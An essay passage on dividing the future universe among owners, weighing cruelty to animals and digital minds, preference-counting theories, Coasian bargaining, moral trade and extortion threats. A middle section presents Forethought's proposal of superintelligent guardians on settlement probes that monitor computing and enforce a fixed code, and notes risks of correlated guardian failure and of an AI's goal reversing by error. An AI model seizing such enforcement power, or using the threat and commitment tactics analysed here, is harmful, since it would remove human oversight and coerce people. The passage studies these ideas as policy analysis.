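Moret proposes that the AI give direct weight to the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. New beings would count once they existed. If the AI instead tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could fill the world with minds that were easy to please. Dividing resources creates a similar problem, because people could gain resources by creating extra claimants, as in the earlier examples of clones and simulated people. Taking a new being's share out of its creator's share would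 remove that incentive.

One objection is that including animals would give weight to predators' wish to hunt. Moret replies that their prey's wish to avoid suffering would also count, and would be stronger. Another objection is that most people would vote against including animals. He answers that everyone affected by a decision has a democratic claim to be considered, and that earlier generations might have voted to leave out many humans.

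Moret is less sure that anyone should try to build such an AI. It might create vast numbers of digital minds because it valued them and fail to notice that they were suffering, or an error might reverse its goal. Trying to include all sentient beings could also provoke a backlash from people who want only humans to count. The danger of accidents is a reason to be cautious about giving an AI such a broad goal, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that only forbids cruelty, and animals need protection from torment more than they need a share of a galaxy.

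### Why a share of one's own may not be enough

Even if the victims' claims are set aside, private shares may leave objectors badly off. Suppose there are 10 billion equal shares and Ana values the use of her own at 1. One owner in a million uses their share cruelly, which makes 10,000 cruel shares, and each costs her *k*. Her total satisfaction is

1 − 10,000*k*.

This is negative once *k* exceeds 1/10,000. So if a cruel share is even a few ten-thousandths as bad by Ana's standards as her own share is good, she would rather nobody had settled any of the universe.

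Making everyone richer would not help. If every share became a thousand times larger, Ana's gain and loss would both grow a thousandfold. A larger share for Ana alone could compensate her, but there aren't enough shares to do this for many people. If *k* is 1, she needs 10,000 shares to break even, which is possible for only one person in 10,000.

The result assumes that Ana cares about other shares only when they are cruel. If she also gained 1 from every share that was not cruel, her total would stay positive until *k* reached almost a million. Almost all of her compensation for the cruelty would then come from the good that everyone else did, rather than from her own share. The people hardest to compensate are those who mind suffering far more than they value happiness.

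These calculations also assume that each cruel share is as bad for Ana as the last. Her objection could instead be bounded, so that her total loss never exceeds a fixed limit, however much cruelty there is. For example, if there are *c* cruel shares, her loss might be 0.8*c*/(*c* + 100), which never reaches 0.8, so her own share, worth 1, always makes up for it. Or her objection could be absolute, so that nothing she owns can make up for any cruelty. The table gives her total satisfaction in each case, with *k* = 0.01 in the linear case.

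| Cruel shares | Linear objection | Bounded objection | Absolute objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.992 | Unacceptable |
| 10,000 | −99 | 0.208 | Unacceptable |
| 20,000 | −199 | 0.204 | Unacceptable |

Someone with a bounded objection is easy to satisfy but does little to protect victims. When the number of cruel shares doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, she loses only another 0.004, so she would give up almost nothing to prevent the increase.

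Absolute objections come in two forms. One person may care only about whether there is any cruelty, so reducing the number of shares with cruelty from 10,000 to one does nothing for them. A single owner can frustrate this wish, just as one owner could frustrate the earlier wish that a certain forest exist nowhere. Another person may think that less cruelty is always better, and so gain from every reduction, but also think that no private benefit could make up for the cruelty that remains.

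### Ignoring objections

A settlement could give outsiders' preferences about a share no weight. The best-known argument for this is in Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets for themselves, from external preferences, about what others get, including their freedom. He argued that counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals.

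Suppose Ben and Cara want the last plot in a community garden equally strongly, and Dan, who doesn't garden, wants Ben to have it. If Dan's wish counts, Ben wins two to one because he has a friend. This seems unfair to Cara, and critics of external preferences like Dan's often describe it as counting Ben's interest twice. Dworkin concluded that people need rights to the freedoms that external preferences would otherwise probably override, such as freedom of speech and worship.

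The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised this argument in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, included in Nino's collection *Rights*, 1992). He wrote that real double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. The remedy would be an equal vote, not a right to any particular freedom. Dan has only one vote in the garden case, and throwing it out would leave him with none. Cara may still have a separate complaint if popularity is a bad way to allocate gardens.

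Hart also pointed out that under Dworkin's argument, people's rights depend on their neighbours' prejudices. As a society grew more tolerant, its members would have fewer rights. The argument also would not protect anyone from a tyrant who never claimed to be serving the general welfare. Dworkin could reply that he offered this as only one possible ground for rights, and that prejudice remains common. But a permanent division of space would have to protect freedoms whatever prejudices people later had, so those freedoms would need another ground.

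The economist John Harsanyi left out moral preferences for a different reason. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he asks people to compare societies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in them, which leads them to choose the society with the highest average satisfaction. He measures satisfaction by personal preferences, which guide everyday life and need not be selfish. Moral preferences are the ones a person has after giving everyone's interests equal weight. They result from the calculation, so he doesn't also count them as inputs to it.

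If Ana's objection to cruelty is a moral preference in this sense, Harsanyi's method need not count it, because the victims' suffering is already in the total. But the total must include the victims. Suppose a practice raises the utility of each of 100 owners by 1 and lowers the utility of each of 1,000 animals by 5. The average gain is 1 if only the owners count, but counting the animals as well turns it into an average loss of about 4.5.

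Harsanyi also refused to count sadism, however many sadists there were. He argued that the reason to satisfy other people's preferences is sympathy, and sympathy cannot require anyone to help sadists hurt people. But this exclusion conflicts with one of his own axioms, a version of the Pareto principle. As with the responses to Sen's theorem, disregarding some preferences sometimes means overriding what everyone prefers. In the hateful society described earlier, both members would rather that neither had anything, so the principle implies that their shares should be emptied, whereas they should keep their goods if their spite doesn't count.

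In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin (1995) calls disregarding some preferences "laundering". Laundering keeps those preferences out of the count, whereas a right blocks certain decisions after society has counted everyone's preferences. Goodin thinks rights alone are not enough, because a state that gives weight to a wish to humiliate people has already insulted them, even if a right then prevents the humiliation.

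He tries to justify laundering by appealing to people's own preferences. Someone may wish not to have a certain desire, or may agree to disregard their meddlesome wishes if others do the same. He argues that even a sadist can enjoy humiliating someone only if society recognises that person's dignity, so the sadist's own desire implies a preference for public respect. This argument doesn't cover people who enjoy hurting animals. An agreement among owners to ignore one another's objections also can't bind the animals, because they never agreed to it.

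Goodin and Dworkin would also disagree about Ana's objection. Goodin thinks that when people decide things together, they tend to hold back selfish wishes and voice public-spirited ones. He cites research finding that American voters reward politicians more for improvements in the national economy than for improvements in their own finances. Ana's objection is public-spirited, so it would survive this kind of laundering, but Dworkin would exclude it because it is external.

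All three philosophers mainly want to restrain bigots and sadists. But Moret's examples suggest that much of the worst suffering would come from convenience. An owner who keeps animals in misery to make meat cheaper has a personal preference in Dworkin's sense, and need not want the animals to suffer or wish to degrade anyone. None of the three methods clearly excludes this preference, so protecting the animals requires counting their own interests against it.

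A rule that ignores external preferences would also disregard people's deepest values when those values are impartial. Suppose all Ben wants is a bigger house and all Ana wants is less cruelty. The rule gives full weight to his aim and none to hers. Its defenders could reply that she may still use her own share to prevent suffering, and that the victims' own claims make her objection unnecessary. This is a good reply if someone represents the victims. But some impartial aims, such as the survival of a species, may involve no victim whose claim could take their place.

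Concern for future generations is another such aim. Goodin notes that, at mid-century death rates, a 40-year-old American had reason to discount the future by about 0.4 per cent a year just for the risk of dying. Yet people vote for projects that will pay off only after their deaths. A society that counted only what its present members wanted for themselves would have less reason to build them.

### Counting objections

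A settlement could avoid silencing Ana by counting every preference according to its strength, whatever it concerns. This assumes that satisfaction matters equally wherever it comes from. The approach respects Ana's values, but it also gives weight to the believer who wants everyone to worship and the sadist who wants more suffering.

With 10 billion people, tiny objections add up, as in the earlier example of mutual restraint. Adding up objections could therefore favour banning a harmless practice that each outsider disliked only slightly, while leaving an owner free to torment animals that few people know or care about. The table compares two such cases.

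| | Unnoticed cruelty | Unpopular but harmless worship |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's gain | 10 | 10 |
| Outsiders' total objection | 5 | 100,000 |
| Victims' loss | 100 | 0 |
| Result if only the owner and outsiders count | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Result if only the owner and victims count | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Result if everyone counts | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Counting the victims' interests corrects the mistake of treating cruelty within someone's share as a purely private matter. But people who worship within their own share are safe from interference only if outsiders' dislike of their religion doesn't count. A system that counted all outsiders' preferences could also reward owners for threatening cruelty.

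T. M. Scanlon gives a similar example in *Rights, Goals, and Fairness*, also in Nino's collection. A majority may be feverishly committed to spreading its religious practices while the minority has only a mild interest in religion. Scanlon thinks this difference is irrelevant to the minority's right to religious freedom. He would compare how important the interests at stake are for anyone, rather than how strongly people feel about them. By this standard, freedom from torment is more urgent than cheap meat, and freedom of worship more urgent than a stranger's wish for conformity.

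Critics object that this imposes values on people who may not share them. Scanlon answers that the case for deferring to preferences rests on the value of autonomy, which is not itself a preference. People who care about autonomy should protect the conditions for it, including freedoms that a majority might vote away. This answer is persuasive for familiar cases such as religion, but less helpful when people disagree about which beings have interests, because someone then has to judge how urgent the interests of an insect or a program are.

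### Setting common limits before dividing

People could agree on a few limits before anyone receives a share, rather than weighing objections case by case. Owners would receive shares that already excluded certain uses, much as buyers of land accept existing building rules. This approach assumes that some claims hold whoever owns the share, that people can agree on a short list of them, and that enforcing the list would do less harm than the cruelty it prevented.

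Limits need not work perfectly to help objectors. If *k* is 0.01, Ana loses 100 from 10,000 cruel shares, far more than her own share can make up for. If limits prevented 999 out of 1,000 cases, ten cruel shares would remain and she would lose only 0.1. She would then be content with her share, although the victims in those ten shares would be no better off.

A common limit burdens some people more than others. A ban on factory farming would take nothing from a vegetarian but would take something a meat-eater values. This doesn't show that the ban is unfair, because no one had a right to make the animals suffer. This argument is weaker when it is unclear whether a practice has victims.

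The border of a share also does not settle which practices to forbid. Goodin recalls the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen's objection that every action affects somebody else. John Stuart Mill had avoided this problem by protecting conduct that does not affect the interests of others that ought to count as rights. But this defines the private sphere by people's rights, so it is circular to use that sphere to decide what rights they have. People have to decide which interests deserve protection before they can say what owners may do in private.

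Anyone who sets a limit on suffering must also decide which beings it protects. Moret's standard would cover every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience. This might restrict a lot of ordinary computing, since he thinks even routines inside a larger program might suffer. A limit that required proof of sentience might leave most digital minds unprotected. It is also unclear how a limit should treat wild nature, because an owner who starts a forest on an empty planet may cause a great deal of suffering without harming any animal directly.

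Whoever writes the list can abuse it. A majority could put a ban on an unpopular religion among the common limits, where it would be harder to escape than an ordinary law. Scanlon's comparison of interests gives a reason to keep such bans off the list, but it would not stop a determined majority from adding them. The list should therefore be short, and the rules for changing it may matter as much as its initial contents.

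### Guardians for distant settlements

Even good limits don't help if no one can enforce them. Forethought argues in *A nightwatchman on every probe* that ordinary punishment would not work across space. News that a distant galaxy had broken the rules might take millions of years to arrive, and each neighbour would prefer to leave enforcement to someone else. If defence is easier than attack, peaceful settlements would be safe, but outsiders might be unable to stop a cruel one.

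Forethought thinks that with so many settlements drifting apart culturally, some would almost certainly go wrong. For example, a billion galaxies with a million settled star systems each would make 10¹⁵ systems. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating astronomical suffering, about 1,000 would do so.

Forethought therefore wants each settlement probe to carry a superintelligent guardian that would enforce a short universal code. The guardian would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would monitor industrial growth, the creation of other AI systems and how people used computing power, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Legitimate authorities could update the code, for instance after a vote. Forethought would also consider delaying the first probes until people had thought carefully about the rules.

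The first version of the code could become permanent, which is dangerous because a code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while dangerous people could evade or rewrite one that is too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought believes the proposal would make little more permanent than is needed to avoid catastrophe, since other schemes would give up diversity altogether or let an AI make every important decision.

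Identical guardians could also share a flaw. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of failing. With a single design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every guardian fails. If 100 independent designs each protected an equal part of space, they would almost certainly not all fail, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one would. If a single failure could destroy the universe, one design would be much safer. If a failure only allowed suffering in the part of space that design protected, an average of 1 per cent of space would be unprotected either way, so using many designs would almost certainly avoid the worst outcome without increasing the average harm. Someone who objects absolutely to any cruelty would still prefer one design.

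Surveillance is the drawback that owners would notice most. Forethought thinks the guardian might have to monitor every large industrial facility, which some people would find incompatible with freedom or privacy. Detecting cruelty to digital minds could be even more intrusive. Forethought notes that from a distance, computers running blissful minds might look the same as computers running copies of a particular person. Computers running minds in agony would probably look the same too, so the guardian would have to examine the minds themselves.

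Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. A physical disaster in one galaxy could not then spread to others, and most lives might be lived after the switch-off, free of surveillance. But Forethought concedes that this would not prevent suffering within a galaxy. Protecting the victims would require guardians that never switched off.

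Forethought would not trust any present government with the power to stop cruelty in every share. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably enforce only a narrow code, and says it would probably oppose the scheme if they could not. This condition is demanding because an enforcer with that much power could also oppress owners who harm no one.

The code would protect property rights and forbid destroying the universe, but the only suffering it would forbid is astronomical suffering, which Forethought describes as many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming on Earth. The inhabitants would govern themselves in other matters, so thousands of owners could each run something like today's factory farms without breaking the code, even though an animal suffers just as much on a small farm as on a large one. A stricter code would protect these animals,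 but guardians would then have to inspect ordinary farms, homes and computers, which is the kind of surveillance Forethought wants to avoid.

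## Whether trade and bargaining can repair the damage

If no common rule forbids a practice and no guardian stops it, people who object can still offer the owner something in exchange for giving it up. Ordinary trade sets prices for goods but not for how one person's use of them affects others. A negotiated deal can cover those effects.

### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people will bargain to an efficient result if it is clear who holds which rights and bargaining costs nothing. As long as some change would benefit everyone involved, someone has a reason to propose it and nobody has a reason to refuse. The deal at *d* = 11, in which Ana gave Ben all of good 1 for 0.3 of good 2, was such a bargain.

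Suppose Ben would gain 10 from mining the rings of a planet in his share, and Ana wants the rings left alone. Both measure their gains and losses in money.

| Ana's loss from mining | If Ben has the right to mine | If Ana has the right to forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ben mines and pays nothing | Ben mines and pays Ana between 6 and 10 |
| 15 | Ana pays Ben between 10 and 15 to stop | Ben doesn't mine and nobody pays |

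The rings survive only if Ana's loss from their destruction would exceed Ben's gain, whoever holds the right. But the right determines who pays. Under ordinary ownership Ben holds it, as in the first column, so Ana has to pay him to preserve the rings.

When the objector is poor, who holds the right also determines what happens to the rings. Suppose Ana would need at least 15 to give her consent but has only 8 to spend. If Ben holds the right, she can't afford to stop him. If she holds it, he won't pay enough to get her consent. Both outcomes are efficient, because in each case no further deal would benefit them both.

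### A price for every spillover

*The Organization of Economic Activity* (Arrow 1969) restates the first welfare theorem to say that a competitive equilibrium is efficient if everything that affects people has a market. On this view, a spillover is a problem because it has no market, and the remedy is to create one by treating each effect of one person's consumption on another as a separate good with its own price.

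Suppose *d* is 5 and Ben needs a permit from Ana for each unit of good 2 that he holds. In one equilibrium, the price of good 1 is 1, the price of good 2 is 1/3 and the price of a permit is 5/3. Ben's endowment is worth 2/3 and a unit of good 2 with its permit costs 2, so he buys a third of a unit. Ana ends with all of good 1 and the rest of good 2. The table compares this with the case in which Ben may hold good 2 freely and Ana would have to pay him to hold less.

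| Who holds the right at the start | Good 2 that Ben ends with | Ana's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Ana | 1/3 | 2 | 1 |

Both outcomes are efficient, but they differ greatly. The permit price, like the result of the swap test, is the same whether *d* measures smoke damage or disapproval, so it doesn't settle whether Ana should have had the right in the first place.

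### Moral trade

People can also make deals about moral disagreements without a formal market. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because the two sides have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and sees nothing wrong with eating meat. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty.

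If Victoria earns $50,000, her gifts to the poor rise from about $100 a year to $500. She would not have given the extra $400 for the sake of the poor alone, but Paul gives up meat in return, which roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Paul thinks $400 a year for the poor is well worth the inconvenience, though he would not have given up meat for the animals' sake. An owner who keeps animals in cramped conditions to save trouble is in much the same position, and might change in return for a modest contribution to something the owner cares about.

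Trade is possible even between people who want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. They agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which both support. Suppose each believes their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each then thinks the two campaign gifts together are worth as much as $500 for their own side. The trade appeals to both if a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for their own campaign.

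Such deals are rare today. Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust, which he divides into two kinds. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat. She could check on him now and then, or both could deposit money that they would lose by cheating. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and no contract can settle that, since even Paul may not be sure.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect advanced AI to help with the first kind of trust. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, they suggest superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and search for deals people would never have noticed. Even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority who cared more could pay for better treatment wherever it was cheap. They also see more room for trade when people differ in patience or attitude to risk. These are good reasons to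 expect more moral trade than there is now, but better contracts don't show what someone would have done without a deal.

### When no price works

Arrow's markets share a weakness with Lindahl's personal prices. Only Ana can sell permits for what Ben does to her, and only Ben needs to buy them, so the two would haggle instead of taking the price as given. With nine billion owners, there would be about 81 billion billion such markets, one for each pairing of a seller with a buyer.

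There may also be no price that balances supply and demand. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, found that this problem is inherent in harmful spillovers. Because a victim can lose only so much, they can violate the condition on mixtures of bundles that equilibrium prices normally require, or a similar condition for firms.

Suppose a laundry earns 100 in clean air and 10 less for every unit of smoke, so that it closes at 10 units. If permits to pollute sell for 1 each, selling 10 brings in 10 and costs the laundry its whole income of 100, while selling 1,000 brings in 1,000 and still costs only 100. So the laundry wants to close and sell permits without limit at any price above zero, and sells none at a price of zero. The factory next door wants a definite number of permits, so no price makes the number offered equal the number wanted.

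The same happens with moral objections that have an upper limit. In the earlier example of a bounded objection, Ana's loss from cruel shares stays below 0.8 however many there are. If she could sell permits for cruelty, she would want to sell an unlimited number at any positive price. The people with the mildest objections to large amounts of cruelty would therefore prevent supply from matching demand.

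Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution to the problem*, accept that Arrow's markets fail in this way but blame the structure of those markets rather than externalities themselves. Their model treats property rights explicitly. Murty (2010), in *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities*, reconciles the two positions. The difficulty arises for harmful things that people can produce, such as pollution, but not for the kind of public commodity in Boyd and Conley's model, which nobody produces.

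A limit on the number of permits can sometimes help. If the law allowed at most 8 units of smoke, the laundry would never close, and at a price of 10 it would be willing to sell any number of permits up to 8. But the limit has to apply before the harm levels off. Ana's bounded objection starts to level off with the first cruel share, so she would still want to sell either every permit or none.

### Agreements that never settle

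Without a workable price, people have to bargain. Arrow doubts that bargaining always leads to an efficient result, even if it costs nothing. When a developer needs every one of many small plots, each owner can hold out to sell last and demand the whole profit, and the project may never happen. Governments avoid this by forcing owners to sell. Arrow sees the same problem in international relations, where countries miss agreements that would benefit all of them because each holds out for most of the gain.

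Groups can also undo one another's deals. In Arrow's example, one person working alone produces 1 unit, two together produce 4, and three together produce 5. Any two of the three can leave and share 4, so all three will stay together only if every pair receives at least 4. The three pairs' shares would then total at least 12. That total counts each person twice, so the three people would need at least 6 units, but they produce only 5.

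Shapley and Shubik (1969), in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*, found the same instability in a game about garbage. Each of *n* people has one bag of garbage and must dump it in somebody's yard. People can compensate each other with payments, and a person's burden is the number of bags in their yard, adjusted for what they pay or receive. An agreement is in the core if no group could reduce its members' total burden by breaking away. With three or more people, the core is empty:

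1. There are *n* bags, and payments only move burdens around, so the burdens always add up to *n*.
2. If everyone except Ana breaks away, they can dump all their bags on her. She can dump only one on them, so their total burden is 1.
3. A safe agreement must therefore give the others a total burden of at most 1, which leaves Ana with at least *n* − 1.
4. The same is true of every other person, so the burdens must add up to at least *n*(*n* − 1). This is more than *n* whenever *n* is at least 3, which contradicts the first step.

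Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara agree to keep one bag each. Ana and Ben can do better by dumping their bags on Cara. She has only one bag to dump on them, so they bear half a bag each on average. Cara, now with two bags, offers to join Ana in dumping on Ben and to take Ben's bag herself. Ana would then have no bags and Cara would have one, so both gain. Ben, now with two bags, can then make Cara the same offer, and so on.

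Everyone's rights are clear in this game, since anyone may dump on anyone. Coase's conditions hold, yet no agreement lasts. A rule that each person must keep their own garbage would end the quarrel. The result also depends on people being able to choose their victims. For pollution that spreads to everybody, economists have shown that some agreements with payments can be safe from breakaway groups, assuming that once a group leaves, the other members stop cutting their pollution for each other's benefit, so that the group suffers too. Noise and smoke in space would rarely reach everyone, and an owner could choose activities that would upset a particular neighbour.

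### What people keep to themselves

Two people bargaining without outside interference may still miss a worthwhile deal if each knows only their own preferences. Suppose Ana would gain 8 if Ben stopped a practice. Ben's gain from the practice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only he knows it. If Ana makes a single offer of *p*, he accepts with probability *p*/10, so her expected gain is (8 − *p*)*p*/10, which is highest when *p* is 4. Ben accepts that offer 40 per cent of the time, but Ana's gain from stopping the practice would exceed his loss 80 per cent of the time. Half of the worthwhile deals therefore fail because she tries to get a good price.

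In 1990, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite studied voluntary, self-financing schemes to fund a public good when only each person knows how much they value it and its cost grows with the number of people. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the chance that any such scheme succeeds falls towards zero as the group grows, even if the good is almost certainly worth its cost.

As with Lindahl's prices, a larger group makes lying more tempting. Suppose a million people object to a practice. Half would pay up to 1 to end it and half up to 3, and the owners want 1.5 per objector. The objectors would pay 2 on average, so a deal could benefit both sides. But someone who would pay 3 can claim to be willing to pay only 1, and the lie will almost certainly not affect whether the practice ends. A scheme therefore can't charge this person much more than it charges the others, who won't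 join if it costs them more than 1. It raises about 1 per person, less than the 1.5 the owners want.

A compulsory tax of 1.5 each would raise the money but leave half the objectors worse off. This is a stronger objection to voluntary deals than free-riding on its own, because it applies to every possible contract of the kind, however well designed. It suggests that bargaining will work best for spillovers that matter to a few people, whereas billions of people could have moral objections to cruelty.

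### Compromise between rivals

Bargaining is easier when people who share a view can act as one, because there are fewer parties. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers two groups competing to control the first AI with general human abilities. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each group has an even chance of winning everything and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so its expected value from competing is 50.

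Tomasik suggests that the two sides could agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep examples of every species and perhaps add lifelike robots. If each side thinks this is 60 per cent as good as victory, each is certain to get 60 per cent of the value of winning. This could satisfy ecologists who love variety and large animals, but not those who want nature left wild, as in the earlier dispute.

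Some people would also rather gamble than accept a guaranteed share. If someone values resources at the square of their amount, an even chance of getting all of *M* is worth *M*²/2, while half of *M* for certain is worth only *M*²/4. Others refuse money. Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise, although they may accept a concession on another sacred value instead.

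The timing of a bargain affects its terms. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow and so should not settle for too little now. But waiting can backfire, as it did for Groupon, which rejected a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Forethought mentions a reason to bargain early: some people are easier to satisfy before they become rich enough to care mainly about their unlimited wants.

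Tomasik's compromises give more to the side with more power, because each side compares an offer with what it could expect from fighting. He regards this as unavoidable. Equal division would improve the position of the weak by guaranteeing each of them a share to fall back on if talks failed, but it would not protect them from what others might then do with their own shares.

Arrow describes a standard prediction that two people who can hurt each other only by refusing to cooperate will reach the best joint outcome and split the gain equally. If cooperation is worth 10 and each gets nothing alone, each ends up with 5. Now suppose Ben can commit himself, if talks fail, to doing something in his share that would leave him 1 worse off and Ana 6 worse off. Failure would then leave them at −1 and −6, so agreement would be worth 17 more than failure. Splitting that gain equally puts each of them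 8.5 above their failure point, which gives Ben 7.5 and Ana 2.5. Ana gets half of what she would have had without the threat, even though Ben never carries it out.

### Threats

This is extortion, and nosy preferences make it easy. If Ana cared only about her own share, Ben would need a way to reach it in order to threaten her. Because she also cares about what happens in his, he only has to find out what she abhors and prepare to do it there. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob would rather Alice had never existed. In a moral trade, by contrast, both people think the world is no worse for their having dealt with each other.

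Alice can profit even if most targets refuse to pay. Suppose carrying out a threat costs her 1 and she demands 50. She comes out ahead on average if more than one target in 51 pays, even if she carries out her threat against all the others.

Bob may not believe her threat, because carrying it out after he has refused would leave her worse off. To convince him, she has to commit herself in advance. Unbreakable contracts would let her do this, so the technology that made them possible would remove one of the main obstacles to extortion as well as one of the main obstacles to moral trade.

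In *Better Futures*, the collection that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill (2025) gives a simple calculation of how much value threats could destroy. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats and the rest for good things. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses only 2 per cent of its value. If they count 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. The table extends the calculation to other weights, with 100 as the value of a future in which nobody carries out a threat.

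| Weight of bad things relative to good ones | Value if 1 per cent of resources goes to threats | Share of resources that would cancel all the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 50% |
| 4 | 95 | 20% |
| 10 | 89 | 9% |
| 100 | −1 | 1% |

In unpublished work, MacAskill puts the right weight between 4 and 10. By that standard, devoting 1 per cent of resources to threats would be bad but far from ruinous. The danger is greater if suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness, since the same resources would then do more harm. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked deeply into threats, and that others hesitate to publish on the subject because learning about threats might encourage people to make them.

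Threats matter even more to people who think the total value of good things has a limit but the total badness of bad things does not, and who count the two separately. By their standards, a rich civilisation soon gets all the good it can, while every additional threat that someone carries out makes things worse. Even if nobody carried out a threat, decent people could still lose most of their resources to extortion, because they would be less willing to make threats themselves.

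Moorhouse and MacAskill still consider trade among people with different values more promising than hoping that everyone will come to agree. They think that if threats could be prevented, trade would achieve at least half of the best possible value according to most of the moral views they consider. The exceptions are views on which each additional galaxy matters as much as the last. If threats are not prevented, they think the result could be worse than extinction. They conclude that preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice.

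### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The most direct safeguard is to forbid the acts that people would threaten. If no owner may torment animals, nobody can credibly offer to refrain from it. This strengthens the earlier case for common limits, because they would protect objectors from extortion as well as protecting victims. But people abhor very different things. Someone could threaten a believer with blasphemy or a nature lover with paving over a planet, and limits that covered every such case would leave owners little freedom.

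A law could instead forbid the threats, as laws against blackmail do. MacAskill points out that existing laws cover only some of them. Threatening violence is a crime, but Bob can legally ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. MacAskill suspects that the threats that matter would be hard to define objectively. Forethought also doubts whether groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or keep to it.

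Part of the difficulty is that a threat can look the same as an honest offer, since in both cases Ana pays Ben to stop doing something she hates. Ben is giving something up for her money if he would have done it anyway, but he is extorting her if he started only so that she would pay him to stop. Ord recognises this danger and gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He replies that people would stop making offers if they believed that the offers made things worse overall. This reply is weaker when many people object, because whoever pays gets relief at once, while other people may face demands from owners who learn from the example.

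Ana could protect herself by committing never to give in. If Ben knows this before he makes his threat, he has nothing to gain by threatening her. But if he first commits to carrying out the threat, her refusal brings about what she fears, so each has a reason to commit before the other. Ben may also carry out a few threats against people who refuse, to frighten the rest. If Ana refuses all payments because she can't tell threats from offers, she also gives up deals with people like Paul.

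Tobias Baumann of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering, proposed another defence in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). Someone who fears threats adopts a new aversion to something harmless, such as a certain pattern of coloured lamps, and treats it as seriously as what they really fear. A threatener can then win the same concession by threatening to light the lamps, and nobody suffers if the threat is carried out. The threatener has to believe that the new aversion is as strong as the old one, and the aversion must not make the person more likely to give in, or it will attract more threats. An AI system might be able to show others that it had such an aversion, but it is hard to see how a human could acquire one on purpose.

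Tomasik proposes that people compromise before the first probes leave, while everyone is still close enough to negotiate and nobody can take more than their share. They could also settle each galaxy with a balanced mixture of groups, so that each group could restrain the others without outside help. This would avoid most of the difficulty of monitoring agreements across great distances. But one group might eliminate the others in some galaxies, and groups that had not been in contact for millions of years might no longer want what their founders agreed to.

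An early settlement could also set a cut-off date, so that objectors could pay owners to stop only practices that began before anyone expected such payments. On Earth, this rule would separate many honest offers from threats, since most farms existed long before anyone thought of paying their owners to close them. It would help little with empty galaxies, where every use is new and the owner has no earlier practice to compare it with.
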